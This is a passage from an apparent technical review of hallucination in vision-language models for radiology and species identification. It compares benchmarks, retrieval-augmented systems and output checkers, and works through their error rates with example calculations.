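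Differences in scoring may also explain why hallucination rates for Google's models vary so much between studies. The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), in which Harrison.ai describes its own radiology model, cites a study with radiologists at Stanford that found a rate of 10.8% for Gemini 2.5. The other rates ranged from 5.7% for Harrison.ai's model to 53.8% for MedRAX. The newer Gemini 3 Flash had a rate of 95.7% on the HalluCXR descriptions. Google's models are unlikely to have become nine times worse. HalluCXR counts the omission of any of 12 findings as a hallucination, so a report can fail without containing anything invented.

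Radiologists can avoid the problems of report-based labels by comparing each answer with the image. In *Visual Large Language Models in Radiology* (2026), two radiologists did this for seven older models and 180 X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans. They found fabricated findings in 74.4% of 2,520 answers. Incomplete labels therefore don't fully explain the high rates, at least for models of that generation. Gemini 2.0 had the lowest rate, 51.7%, and the radiologists judged 95.6% of its descriptions plausible for the diagnosis it gave, whether or not the findings were in the image.

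Fabrications fell from 81.4% to 67.4% when the prompt included the patient's age, sex and complaint. However, only the longer prompt asked which finding had led to the diagnosis. Accuracy rose from 10.6% to 24.0%, and the models often justified their answers with the patient's symptoms without mentioning the image.

Human readers also sometimes disagree with an answer key. In a test by Lotfinia and colleagues, three readers scored 58.8%, 73.8% and 81.3% on 80 questions about chest X-rays. Gemma-4-26B scored 69.0% on the 71 questions it answered, better than the weakest reader, and Qwen3-VL-32B scored 45.0%. Neither HalluCXR nor Bio-VQA reports human scores for comparison, so their error rates reflect both the models' failings and the difficulty of the questions.

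### Questions that contain a false claim

Some tests mislead the model on purpose. Cao and Peng (2026), in *Benchmarking VLM Medical Hallucination Across 5 Modalities*, present Multi-Med, a benchmark of 1,000 questions about CT scans, MRI scans, chest X-rays, heart tracings and tissue slides. A quarter are ordinary questions. The rest come with the wrong kind of image, assume something untrue, or openly suggest a false answer. The table shows the accuracy of some of the ten models tested.

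| Model | Ordinary | Wrong kind of image | False assumption | False suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 62.8% | 98.8% | 92.0% | 38.0% |
| GPT-4o | 64.0% | 99.2% | 83.2% | 34.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 64.8% | 97.6% | 74.8% | 19.6% |
| MedGemma-4B | 51.2% | 52.4% | 2.4% | 2.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 42.8% | 48.8% | 52.0% | 17.6% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 22.8% | 4.4% | 0.0% | 2.8% |
| Average of all ten | 51.3% | 64.8% | 45.9% | 15.8% |

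The three strongest models do about equally well on ordinary questions and differ mainly in how they handle false claims, so their rankings depend on the mix of questions Cao and Peng used. The mix also affects comparisons between kinds of image. Heart tracings came with the fewest false suggestions and the most ordinary questions, so the average model should have scored about 48% on them. It scored 42.6%, so heart tracings are harder than the raw scores suggest.

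Cao and Peng note that medical models did worse than general ones of the same size. MedGemma-4B scored lower than Qwen3-VL-4B mostly because it accepted nearly every false claim in the misleading questions. The two models also come from different companies and are built on different base models, so the gap may have little to do with medical training. The paper describes a check of every question but no review by clinicians.

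### Hard cases and newer models

HalluCXR and Multi-Med mostly tested models that companies have since replaced. Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, tested newer models on 32 real cases, mostly orthopaedic. An orthopaedic surgeon graded each answer against what had happened to the patient, and a panel of 19 physicians reviewed the grades. Of 224 answers, 47 (21.0%) passed. Microsoft Copilot and Sarvam 105B did best, passing 8 cases each. Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash each passed 7, and ChatGPT 5.6 Sol passed 5. These differences are small enough to be due to chance.

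The researchers chose every case because it contained something they expected a model to get wrong, so 79% is not an estimate of everyday error. It also isn't a fabrication rate, because many answers failed for missing a second fracture or recommending needless surgery. In one case, however, systems invented a fracture and an operation to fix it, and overlooked the implant the patient had.

All seven systems failed the same 11 cases, and on nine of the 11 multiple-choice cases most systems chose the same wrong option. A doctor who consulted a second system would often have received the same wrong answer. Because the systems shared these failures, their 224 answers contain less information than 224 independent ones would, so the published margin of error, 16.2–26.8%, is probably too narrow.

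Sharma and colleagues presented six of the scenarios as both multiple-choice and open questions. In 16 of 42 comparisons, a system passed one version and failed the other. They attribute this to the format, but they also found that systems sometimes gave different answers to the same question on different dates. Because the comparisons used only one answer per question, some of the 16 reversals may be ordinary variation. In a case with a misleading patient history, all seven systems chose the correct option, but three had misread the image. The score was 57% with the reasoning marked as well, and would have been 100% if only the option had been marked.

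Other recent tests suggest that reading the image is the main difficulty. *ABRA* (2026) has models operate a radiology image viewer. When given the correct findings, Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked them successfully every time and GPT-5.4 did so 98% of the time. When the models had to find the lesions themselves, their success rates fell to 2% and 3%, and the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 25%.

Models have improved quickly at diagnosis. On a test of difficult cases called Radiology's Last Exam, the best model scored about 30% in September 2025, compared with 83% for radiologists. Two months later, *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Singh, 2025) reported 51% for Gemini 3.0 Pro and 45% for trainees.

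The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* describes a second version of the test, which lets models answer "I don't know". This version has 200 cases and a maximum of 2,000 points. A correct answer given with high confidence earns full points, a wrong one loses as many, and "I don't know" scores zero. Radiologists scored 988.7, and the best of 16 models, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model, almost equal to the radiologists, but scored fewer points than Claude Fable 5.

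The two rankings can differ because accuracy alone rewards guessing, whereas this penalty matches a 50% confidence target in the scheme of Kalai and colleagues. If the penalties equal the rewards at every level of stated confidence, a model that is more than 50% sure gains by claiming full confidence. The rule would then encourage models to abstain, but not to report moderate doubt honestly.

There are still few results for the GPT-6 family. *The Value of System 1 Models in Medicine* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Luna Decisions scored 0.95 for pneumonia in children, 0.73 for findings on chest X-rays and 0.65 for the position of lines and tubes. The best of the four models compared scored 0.81 on the last task. Neither Zhou and colleagues nor Rayeed and colleagues tested proprietary models, so their results do not show how often the leading models of late 2026 invent species names.

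### The meaning of "wrong" in biology and medicine

A species test usually asks for one name, and the answer is right or wrong. A chest X-ray report makes many claims, and HalluCXR marks the whole output as hallucinated if any of them fails. Suppose a model judges each of 12 findings correctly 90% of the time, independently. It will make at least one error in 1 − 0.9¹², or 72%, of its reports. A 72% error rate can therefore come from a model that is fairly accurate on each X-ray finding, whereas a species model with the same rate names only 28% of animals correctly.

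Omissions are rare in species naming, except when a model declines to answer, but they make up 30% of the errors in HalluCXR. A broader answer such as "some kind of cat" is still correct in biology, whereas *Visual Large Language Models in Radiology* accepts a broader diagnosis only if it would lead to similar care. A report that puts a pneumothorax on the wrong side describes the finding almost correctly, but using it to guide treatment would be dangerous.

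In biology, too, a mistake can be dangerous even when the two species are close in the classification. The death cap, *Amanita phalloides*, and the edible Caesar's mushroom, *Amanita caesarea*, belong to the same genus, so mistaking one for the other would score a hierarchical precision of 6/7.

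## Trials of retrieval: giving the model outside knowledge before it answers

Many of the facts that models get wrong are in field guides, museum databases and medical textbooks. Retrieval adds such material to the prompt, so the model doesn't need to have memorised it. Trials show that this can greatly improve accuracy. Retrieval also creates a new kind of error, because the search can return material about a different species or patient and the model can repeat it.

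### How a retrieval system works

The system in *DeepTaxon* identifies species from photographs. Its index holds 400,000 labelled photographs of 10,000 species, each converted by an image encoder into a vector. When a user submits a new photograph, the encoder converts that too, and the program ranks the stored photographs by cosine similarity:

similarity = q · r / (|q| |r|)

Here q is the vector of the new photograph and r is the vector of a stored one. The score is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and falls as the angle between them grows.

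DeepTaxon works down this ranking until it has 16 different species, because the top photographs might all show one common moth. It takes the four most similar photographs of each species. The prompt contains the user's photograph, the 64 reference photographs and the classification of each candidate species. A version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B compares them in writing, then either names one of the 16 species or answers "Discovery", meaning that none of them matches.

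Other systems follow the same steps but retrieve different material, which affects which errors they can repair. Labelled images help with errors about the picture, because the model can compare the user's photograph of a moth with those of known species. Encyclopedia text, such as the Wikipedia articles that some dataset builders give to captioning models, helps with errors about the world. An article can name the host plant of a moth the system has identified, but it cannot show whether a wing spot is visible in the user's photograph.

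Past clinical reports can lead a model to include a finding it would otherwise omit. But they describe other patients, so they are not evidence that this patient has the finding.

### Splitting the error in two

A retrieval system can fail by fetching the wrong item or by misusing the right one:

total error = P(right item retrieved) × P(error, given the right item) + P(wrong item retrieved) × P(error, given the wrong item)

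Suppose a system retrieves the right species page for 80% of photographs and answers 5% of those incorrectly. For the other 20%, it retrieves the wrong page and answers 70% of those incorrectly. The total error rate is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.04 + 0.14 = 0.18, or 18%.

Most of this error comes from retrieving the wrong page. Halving the number of wrong pages would lower the total error rate to 11.5%, while halving the error rate on right pages would lower it only to 16%. A wrong page doesn't always produce a wrong answer, because the model may not use it or the two species may share the fact in question.

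When a wrong page causes an error, the model often describes the wrong species accurately. Comparing the answer with the page does not reveal the error, because the model has summarised the page correctly. In radiology, the equivalent is an accurate description of another patient's disease.

The results in *DeepTaxon* allow the same calculation with real numbers. The system cannot name a species that is missing from its candidates, so its error rate in that case is 100%. The last two columns of the table split the total error, in percentage points, between cases where the correct species is missing from the candidates and cases where it is present.

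| Candidate species | Right species among them | Correct final answers | Error from missing species | Error from wrong choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 59.4% | 49.6% | 40.7 | 9.8 |
| 8 | 70.2% | 55.7% | 29.8 | 14.5 |
| 16 | 79.8% | 60.1% | 20.2 | 19.7 |
| 32 | 86.5% | 61.6% | 13.5 | 24.9 |

With the usual 16 candidates, retrieval and the choice among candidates contribute about equally to the errors, although the paper argues that the choice is the bottleneck. Doubling the list to 32 brings in the right species for another 6.7% of photographs but raises accuracy by only 1.6 points, because the model chooses wrongly more often from the longer list.

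Retrieval without training did badly. Always choosing the species of the most similar photograph gave an accuracy of 34.6%. The untrained Qwen model reached only 24.9% when given 16 candidates and four photographs of each. Reducing this to four candidates and one photograph of each raised its accuracy to 32.8%.

The researchers first trained the model on 76,621 written comparisons in which another model had reached the right decision. They then trained it on 10,500 hard cases, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct decisions. Together, these steps raised accuracy from 24.9% to 60.1%.

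The trained system also worked with a new index of butterflies, identifying 80.4% of the test photographs. Choosing the most similar reference photograph gave the correct identification for 64.9%. A Qwen model ten times larger scored 20.1%, but it had no reference photographs to compare.

### Species missing from the index

*DeepTaxon* also reports results for pictures of species that were not in the index, where the correct answer was "Discovery". The system gave that answer for 49.4% of flowers, 42.9% of dogs and 15.6% of butterflies, so it gave more than four in five of these butterflies the name of some other species. It recognised nearly all cars and aircraft as absent from the index, but that is much easier, since they look nothing like any organism in it.

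A common alternative is to reject any answer whose confidence falls below a threshold. One such method correctly rejected 18.9% of the butterflies, slightly more than DeepTaxon, but it correctly identified only 18.9% of the species it was meant to recognize.

DeepTaxon's training used the label "Discovery" whenever the right species was missing from the candidates. With a list of 16 candidates, this happens for one in five photographs of known species. A biologist who receives this answer therefore cannot tell whether the species is new to science, known but missing from the index, or in the index but ranked below 16th by the search.

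The test also provides little evidence about very rare species, which would have far fewer photographs than the index's average of 40. Accuracy fell from 60.1% to 52.7% when each candidate had one reference photograph instead of four, which suggests that sparse coverage would reduce accuracy.

These figures count correct decisions but not false statements in the written comparisons. In one example, the untrained model rejected a white-plumed honeyeater perched on a wire, although the right species was among its candidates. Its written explanation was that similar birds are "typically found in trees rather than on wires", which is a fabricated habitat rule. It is unknown how often the trained system produces such fabricated reasons.

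### Findings copied from another patient

A species index can contain the right answer because facts about one white-plumed honeyeater usually apply to another, but even the best match in a collection of X-ray reports describes a different patient. In *When Retrieval Hurts*, Idoko, Olabisi and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters. They had LLaVA-1.5, an older general-purpose model, write reports on 100 chest X-rays, giving it either no other reports, three reports from similar X-rays, or three deliberately mismatched ones.

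The researchers used software to check each machine-written report for the 14 CheXpert observations, and called a finding unsupported if the radiologist's report did not contain it. They also calculated an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of reported findings that are correct) with recall (the share of real findings that the model reports).

| Reports supplied | F1 | Outputs with an unsupported finding | Outputs with an unsupported finding that also occurs in the supplied reports | Omission rate |
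|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 32% | 0% | 80% |
| From similar films | 0.40 | 80% | 76% | 74% |
| Mismatched | 0.04 | 98% | 98% | 78% |

Giving the model similar reports doubled its F1 score but also raised the share of outputs with an unsupported finding from 32% to 80%. Retrieval would have looked like a clear success if only the F1 score had been reported.

Some of the overlap could be coincidence, because three reports mention many findings. Idoko and colleagues therefore checked the outputs written without retrieval against the reports that retrieval would have supplied. Of these outputs, 18% shared an unsupported finding with those reports, so coincidence explains less than a quarter of the 76%.

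The wording of the outputs is further evidence of copying. When the model was given similar reports, 95% of its outputs contained at least eight consecutive words that matched a retrieved report but not the radiologist's own. No output written without retrieval contained such a run. The copied text included the position of a catheter and the phrase "right breast is absent", which put one patient's surgical history in another's report.

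For 24 of the 28 films without an abnormal finding (86%), the search retrieved at least one abnormal report. Idoko and colleagues conclude that the encoder's similarity scores reflect anatomy and the way the film was taken more than disease. A simpler explanation is the mix of reports in the collection. If the stored reports were also 28% normal, three chosen at random would include at least one abnormal report 1 − 0.28³, or 98%, of the time, so the search did slightly better than chance. Supplying fewer reports, or adding more normal ones to the collection, might therefore help even with the same encoder.

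Raising the similarity threshold would probably not help, because the best match had an average similarity of 0.944 when retrieval added an unsupported finding and 0.941 when it did not. In a simulation, keeping only reports whose findings overlapped with those of the film removed 61% of the unsupported findings from the retrieved material without losing any useful ones.

However, that filter used the radiologist's findings, which a real system would not have. When the researchers used the model's own first draft instead, the retrieved reports covered only 16% of the real findings, down from 60%. In this simulation, they also measured only the retrieved reports and did not have the model write new outputs from the filtered ones.

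The collection had only 400 films, and the model missed most real findings under every condition, so the rates may not apply to current systems. Findings the radiologist left out affect every condition, so they don't explain the large differences between the three conditions.

### Training a model when to trust what it retrieved

Over-reliance occurs when a model abandons a correct answer because of retrieved material. *RULE* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) measured this with yes-or-no questions about X-rays and eye images. Between 47% and 59% of the medical model LLaVA-Med's errors with retrieval were on questions it had answered correctly without retrieval.

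RULE tries two remedies. The first limits how many reports the model receives. For each possible number, the researchers measure the error rate a on n held-out questions and choose a maximum acceptable rate b. They then calculate how easily chance could have produced a rate as low as a if the true rate were b. One of their two formulas for this is

p = exp(−n[a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b))])

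With 1,000 questions, an observed error rate of 20% and a maximum of 25%, p is about 0.0009, so the evidence is strong. With only 100 questions, p is about 0.5 and the evidence is too weak. The guarantee holds only if future questions resemble the held-out ones, which may not be true at another hospital.

The second remedy is preference training. The researchers collect questions that the model answered correctly without retrieval but wrongly with it, and train the model to prefer the correct answer to the wrong one. The table shows the accuracy with each remedy and with beam search, which was run without retrieval. Beam search is a decoding rule that keeps several partial answers and chooses the most probable complete one.

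| Method | IU-Xray | Eye images | MIMIC-CXR |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Med | 75.5% | 63.0% | 75.8% |
| Beam search, no retrieval | 76.9% | 80.9% | 81.6% |
| Plain retrieval | 77.2% | 66.2% | 67.4% |
| Calibrated number of reports | 78.6% | 80.6% | 76.5% |
| Preference training with plain retrieval | 84.1% | 84.8% | 80.1% |
| Both remedies | 87.8% | 87.1% | 83.9% |

Plain retrieval made the model worse on MIMIC-CXR, and the two remedies more than reversed the loss. But beam search alone achieved most of the improvement on that collection. Preference training also gave the model practice with the same style of question. Xia and colleagues did not compare it with equivalent training without retrieval, so the table does not show how much of the gain depends on the retrieved reports.

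The same group extended the approach to microscope slides in *MMed-RAG* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2024). The system first identifies the kind of image and selects a matching search model. It then discards retrieved reports ranked below a sharp drop in similarity. Its training also discourages the model from answering without using the image.

To test for copying, the researchers replaced eye images with noisy, unrelated ones but kept the reports retrieved for the originals. When the model had answered a question incorrectly from the wrong image, adding the reports produced the correct answer 55.1% of the time. After training, this fell to 28.2%. The first figure overstates the evidence of copying, because on a yes-or-no question any change to a wrong answer makes it right, even a random one.

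Xia and colleagues also report that over-reliance fell from 43.3% to 8.4%, but they define the rate in two ways. One passage defines it as the share of originally correct answers that retrieval makes wrong, and another as the share of all errors caused by retrieval. If a model answered 630 of 1,000 questions correctly before retrieval and 340 incorrectly afterwards, a rate of 43.3% would mean that retrieval made 273 answers wrong under the first definition and 147 under the second.

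MMed-RAG scored 89.5% on IU-Xray, 87.9% on eye images and 83.6% on MIMIC-CXR, close to RULE on all three. Its headline improvement of 43.8% in "factual accuracy" is the average of an 18.5% relative gain on questions and a 69.1% relative gain on written reports. The gain on reports is based on word overlap with the radiologist's report, which does not count invented findings.

### Choosing better material

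Another approach trains the search itself. Mazor and Hope (2025), in *LVLM-Aware Multimodal Retrieval for RAG-Based Medical Diagnosis with General-Purpose Models*, present CLARE, which learns to favour images and texts that lead the answering model to the correct diagnosis. The model answers once for each retrieved item, and the system combines the answers:

P(answer) = Σₖ P(answer, given item k) × weight of item k

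Suppose a model retrieves three ultrasound images with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and using each image in turn, it estimates the probability of cancer as 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1. The combined probability is 0.53. Changing the weights to 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 lowers it to 0.46 and reverses the diagnosis, although the patient's image is the same.

Mazor and Hope found that different retrieved images often led to different predictions. This happened in 3% of cases on breast ultrasounds and up to 93% on a set of eye photographs, where 14 possible labels gave predictions more ways to differ. With Qwen2-VL, training the search raised accuracy on such cases from 45% to 58% but left accuracy on the other cases unchanged. Average accuracy across five classification tests was 59% without retrieval, 64% with standard retrieval and 67% with CLARE.

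An ideal selector that chose the correct answer whenever any retrieved item produced it would have reached 71%. This upper limit is generous because it counts lucky guesses. When Mazor and Hope had OpenAI's o3 choose the most useful item, it generally did worse than CLARE's weighted average.

Retrieval can supply general medical knowledge instead of similar cases. *AMANDA* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2025) combines LLaVA-Med with several GPT-4o agents. One agent extracts medical terms and looks them up in SPOKE, a database of 42 million biomedical entities and the links between them. Another asks follow-up questions about the image.

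AMANDA raised the average score from 42.1% to 61.5%, but little of this came from retrieval. Removing retrieval lowered scores by 0.7 to 1.5 points on two benchmarks, compared with 3.4 to 5.8 points for removing the follow-up questions. On ProbMed, which Wang and colleagues use to measure hallucination, the score rose from 30.6% to 77.9%. They did not repeat the removal experiment there, so it is unclear how much retrieval contributed to that improvement.

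### Errors in the source

A correctly retrieved item can still contain wrong or unsuitable information. For example, a system that retrieves from public resources could repeat the outdated porcupine name that Paez Salamanca found in them. *DeepTaxon* recommends curating the index carefully but does not test how mislabelled photographs affect the answers.

A model can also copy comparisons with earlier scans from another patient's retrieved report. *Retrieval-Grounded Multi-View Reasoning for Clinically Reliable Radiology Report Generation* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed to reduce the influence of retrieved text that the image does not support. Two physicians reviewed reports on 22 examinations from a Chinese hospital. They found unsupported comparisons with earlier scans in 20 of the baseline's reports and nine of the new system's. Unsupported statements about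 devices or procedures fell from 15 reports to seven.

Even so, 20 of the new system's 22 reports still contained something incorrect or unsupported, compared with all 22 from the baseline. The sample is small, and Fan and colleagues could not confirm that the physicians were unaware of which system had written each report.

In an automatic evaluation on MIMIC-CXR, adding only retrieval raised F1 from 0.460 to 0.477 but also raised the hallucination rate from 41.5% to 46.0%. The complete system, which also predicts whether each finding is present, lowered that rate to 39.1%. The researchers did not test the complete system with retrieval removed on this dataset, so the improvement may have occurred despite retrieval.

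On the Chinese films, giving the complete system the correct findings lowered its hallucination rate from 87.5% to 26.3%. Most of the remaining fabrication therefore seems to come from misreading the film, and better reports from other patients would not fix that.

### Higher accuracy with more fabrication

Trials by Idoko and colleagues and by Fan and colleagues counted unsupported findings directly. Most of the others measured only accuracy or similarity to a reference text. *Making medical vision-language models think causally across modalities with retrieval-augmented cross-modal reasoning* (2026) still takes this approach, using MMed-RAG's tests and scoring written reports by word overlap.

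In *Reducing Hallucinations of Medical Multimodal Large Language Models with Visual Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), Chu, Zhang and colleagues asked a medical model called RadFM whether particular diseases were present in chest X-rays. When they also gave it five similar X-rays with their reports, recall rose from 0.206 to 0.920, while precision fell from 0.921 to 0.770.

For every 1,000 diseases present, the model would have recognised 206 without retrieval and 920 with it. False reports of disease would have risen from about 18 to about 275. These counts are approximate because the paper's F1 scores do not follow exactly from its precision and recall. Omissions fell sharply but fabrications increased about fifteenfold, although the paper's title describes the result as reducing hallucinations.

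Chu and colleagues report that the benefits extended to rare diseases, for which a model has seen fewer positive examples. But the questions came from diseases named in the reports, so "yes" may often have been the correct answer, as it was in HalluCXR. Retrieval could then have raised the scores by making the model say "yes" more often. To rule this out, the researchers would need to report how often the model correctly said a disease was absent.

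## Trials of checking: testing the output after it is written

Retrieval changes what a model has to work with before it answers, but wrong answers remain. Checkers can catch some of them afterwards. If e is the share of outputs that are wrong, s a checker's sensitivity and c its specificity, the share of wrong outputs among those that pass is

e(1 − s) / [e(1 − s) + (1 − e)c]

The numerator is the share of outputs that are wrong but pass the check, and the denominator adds the share that are correct and pass. In the earlier example of 1,000 captions, e = 0.10, s = 0.8 and c = 0.9, so 0.02/(0.02 + 0.81), or 2.4%, of the captions that pass are wrong. The checker discards 17% of all the captions, and slightly more than half of those were correct.

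The remaining error rate depends heavily on the model as well as the checker. If half the model's outputs are wrong before checking, the same checker leaves an error rate of 18%.

### Looking up the name

A database lookup rejects an invented name such as *Hieracium beaconsense*, but it accepts any real name, even one that is wrong for the photograph. When Zhou and colleagues asked small models to name animals freely, only 9.6% of the answers in one sample were names that do not exist. If a fifth of the answers were correct, removing the invented names would lower the error rate among the remaining answers from 80% to 78%.

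Making models choose from a list of real species prevents most invented names, but they can still choose the wrong species. In the multiple-choice version of the test, 19.3% of answers named one of 41 listed species that appeared in none of the images.

The lookup discards little correct output, apart from names missing from the database. Checking the location too would catch errors such as ChatGPT placing *Bassariscus sumichrasti* in Colombia, but it would also reject a genuine first record of a species outside its known range.

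### Measuring again with a separate tool

Chest X-rays of intensive-care patients often show a breathing tube in the windpipe. Radiologists measure how far its tip lies above the carina, the ridge where the windpipe divides. In *FactCheXcker*, Heiman, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built a checker that repeats this measurement.

A language model, GPT-4o mini, turns each measurement in a machine-written report into a query, such as the distance between the tube and the carina. It then writes a short program that calls image-analysis tools to find both points and convert the distance from pixels to centimetres. It uses the result to correct the report, or deletes the mention of the tube if the tools find none. A fixed rule classes 3–7 cm as correct placement, because GPT-4o mini could not reliably compare a number with a threshold.

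Heiman and colleagues tested the system on reports that 11 models wrote for MIMIC-CXR films. They normally ran the tools only when a report mentioned a tube, but also tried running them on every film.

| Average of 11 models | Original reports | Tools run if the report mentions a tube | Tools run on every film |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | 1.93 cm | 0.82 cm | 0.82 cm |
| Reported tubes that are real | 49% | 65% | 57% |
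| Real tubes that are reported | 51% | 51% | 99% |

The paper's 135% improvement in measurement error is the reduction divided by the new error. The reduction is 58% of the original error.

In its normal form, the system cannot repair omissions. Running the tools on every film finds nearly all the tubes, but it also adds the tools' false alarms to the reports. For every model, 57% of the reported tubes are then real, which is a decline for the six models that were originally best.

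Checking also changed the reports' conclusions about tube placement. Reports by one model, MAIRA-2, originally described placement correctly for 97% of well-placed tubes but only about 3% of badly placed ones. After checking, the figures were 83% and 77%. The checker therefore raised more false alarms but caught most of the dangerous placements.

Measurements became less accurate for one model, RadFM, but it reported only 5% of the tubes and so provided few cases. Radiologists reviewed 20 failures of the system and attributed 12 to confusion between tubes, seven to haze over the carina and one to a rotated image.

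### Comparing each phrase with the image

Most specialist claims are not measurements. *Woodpecker* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2023) presented an early general method. It extracts the main concepts from a text, writes questions about them and answers the questions from the image. It then turns the answers into a list of claims and corrects the text to match. The method uses object detectors, which limits it to things that a detector has learned to find, so a detector trained on dogs and bicycles cannot determine whether a moth's proboscis is visible.

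Mahmood and colleagues trained a network to check chest X-ray findings one at a time. They took real findings from radiologists' reports and made false ones by reversing them, changing their location or substituting a different finding. This produced more than 27 million examples. Given an X-ray and a finding, the network predicts whether the finding is real and where it should be. *Anatomically-Grounded Fact Checking of Automated Chest X-ray Reports* (Mahmood, Reyes and colleagues, 2024) reports that using an earlier version of the network to correct reports improved the reports' quality by more than 40%.

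The newer network separated real from false findings with 90–94% accuracy on four collections, but the false findings greatly outnumber the real ones. If the test sets had the same mix as the full collections, a checker that called everything false would have scored 73–92%. Accuracy alone therefore gives little idea of how many correct findings the network would discard.

Mahmood and colleagues also compared the network's error scores with scores based on the correct findings, and found an agreement of 0.997, where 1 is perfect. The published scores are averages over all the films for each report-writing model, such as 0.622 and 0.626 for XrayGPT. Mistakes on individual reports can cancel out in an average, so the agreement is better evidence that the network can compare models than that it can approve a single report.

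The network does not check for omissions. It was also trained on random errors, whereas a report-writing model tends to produce false findings that are plausible for the film, and these are probably harder to detect.

Sanogo and Ardiccioni had a model re-examine parts of the image. Their program detects uncertain claims from signs such as high entropy and hedging words. It then enlarges areas that received little attention and prompts the model with a specific question about each. This lowered the hallucination rate of Qwen2.5-VL-7B by 9.8 percentage points on general images. The gain may not carry over to radiology, where cropping to the correct structure made models less accurate in *Why Does Grounding Hurt Medical VQA?*.

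### Asking the model to check itself

A model can also judge its own answer without extra tools. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with six open models and five sets of medical questions about images. Each model answered a question and then, in a fresh context, judged whether the answer was correct. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers.

The models were also more likely to accept their own errors than those of other models. After adjustment for how lenient each checker was overall and how convincing each model's errors were, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.32 to 8.53 times higher when the checker had produced it. A checker that accepts half of other models' wrong answers would therefore accept 70–90% of its own.

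When the model solved the problem again without seeing its first answer, the new answer was the same as the original wrong one or compatible with it in 79.0% of cases. A model that mistakes a skin fold for a pneumothorax will therefore probably make the same mistake on a second attempt.

Jin and colleagues therefore designed MirageCheck. The model first produces a rival to its original answer, then turns the difference between them into a neutral question about the image. If the answers are "effusion" and "no effusion", the question might be whether the lower corner of the lung looks sharp or blunted. The model answers this question without access to either diagnosis, and the original answer passes only if the observation supports it.

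The table uses the study's average rates and starts with 58.8% of the answers wrong, as in one of its experiments. The last two columns come from the passed-output formula.

| Check | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers accepted | Accepted answers that are wrong | All answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge the answer | 27% | 84% | 55% | 23% |
| Solve again and compare | 10% | 95% | 57% | 8% |
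| Describe the image, then judge | 41% | 74% | 53% | 35% |
| MirageCheck | 60% | 62% | 48% | 51% |

MirageCheck removes the most errors, but it also rejects 38% of the correct answers, and nearly half of the answers it accepts are still wrong.

Self-checks can also lower accuracy when a model uses them as feedback. After five rounds of revision guided by ordinary self-checks, average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%. With MirageCheck, a better check, it stayed about the same, at 41.3%.

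### Sampling several answers

A model that is guessing may give different answers each time it is asked the same question. Semantic entropy measures this variation. A program samples several answers, groups those with the same meaning and calculates the entropy across the groups. If six of ten equally weighted answers report an effusion and four report none, the entropy is 0.97 bits. If all ten agree, it is zero. *Hallucination Filtering in Radiology Vision-Language Models Using Discrete Semantic Entropy* (2025) uses this measure to filter out radiology answers with high entropy.

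The method misses errors that the model repeats every time. *UniVRSE* (Liao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) attributes such errors in medical models to strong expectations learned from text. Its remedy extends an earlier method called vision-amplified semantic entropy. It samples answers from mildly altered versions of the image, such as small rotations, and from a version degraded by noise. It then calculates the entropy of the contrast between the two sets of answers.

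Suppose 90% of the answers report an effusion with the original film, and 90% still do with the noisy one. Ordinary entropy is low in both cases, even though the film has made little difference to the answer. Comparing the two sets of answers is meant to reveal this. For a full report, the program splits the text into claims and tests a question about each one.

Liao and colleagues found that this detected hallucinations better than earlier methods on six datasets and three medical models. *VIHD* (2026) reports a further improvement from intervening in the layers where the image has the most influence. Both methods probably raise false alarms on normal findings such as "no pneumothorax", for the same reason as CLEAR, the phrase-blurring method.

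### Signals inside the model

Sampling requires many runs, so some detectors use signals the model produces while writing, such as its attention to the image. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, tested seven detectors on captions of 5,000 everyday photographs. They compared the detectors with a rule that uses only a word's position in the caption, because models tend to invent objects later in a description.

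The two best detectors, both based on attention, scored an invented object higher than a real one about 81% of the time on average across six models. The position rule did so 80% of the time, without using the image or the meaning of the text. Detectors based on the probabilities of output words did so 70–72% of the time.

Further tests on LLaVA-1.5-13B showed that the two attention-based detectors also relied on position in the caption. Their performance barely changed when Chen and colleagues replaced the photograph with a blank image but kept the caption. When they told the model to describe the smallest and least obvious objects first, fabrications appeared earlier and the performance of both detectors fell to near chance.

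Relying on position would be a serious weakness for a detector in radiology, where reports often follow a standard order. The detector might flag whatever comes last, true or not. The study did not test medical images.

Combining the detectors worked better than using any one alone. Position alone scored 0.51 on a summary measure of precision across all thresholds, and all the detectors together scored 0.71. Adding the two attention-based detectors to position barely raised the score. The output-probability detectors were weaker on their own, but adding them to all the others still raised the score by 0.05, because they caught different errors.

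### Choosing among answers when only some claims can be checked

A system can generate several answers and choose the best instead of rejecting a bad one. *Best-of-Evidence* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to medical questions where a checker cannot reliably judge a whole answer but can test some of its claims. The system generates 16 answers and lists claims that the answers support or contradict, such as the type of scan, the body part and the main finding. Checking one claim can therefore raise the scores of some answers and lower those of others.

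The system has a budget of 16 units for checks. A structured lookup uses 1 unit, a visual judgement of one claim uses 4, and a judgement of a whole answer uses 8. The system repeatedly chooses the check with the highest expected benefit per unit. A claim that all the leading answers share is not worth checking, because the result would not change which answer the system chooses.

The gains over a simple majority vote were small:

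| Test | Gain over majority vote, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| VQA-Med | 0.26 | −0.47 to 0.99 |
| PathVQA | 0.43 | 0.05 to 0.81 |
| PMC-VQA | 0.58 | 0.19 to 0.97 |
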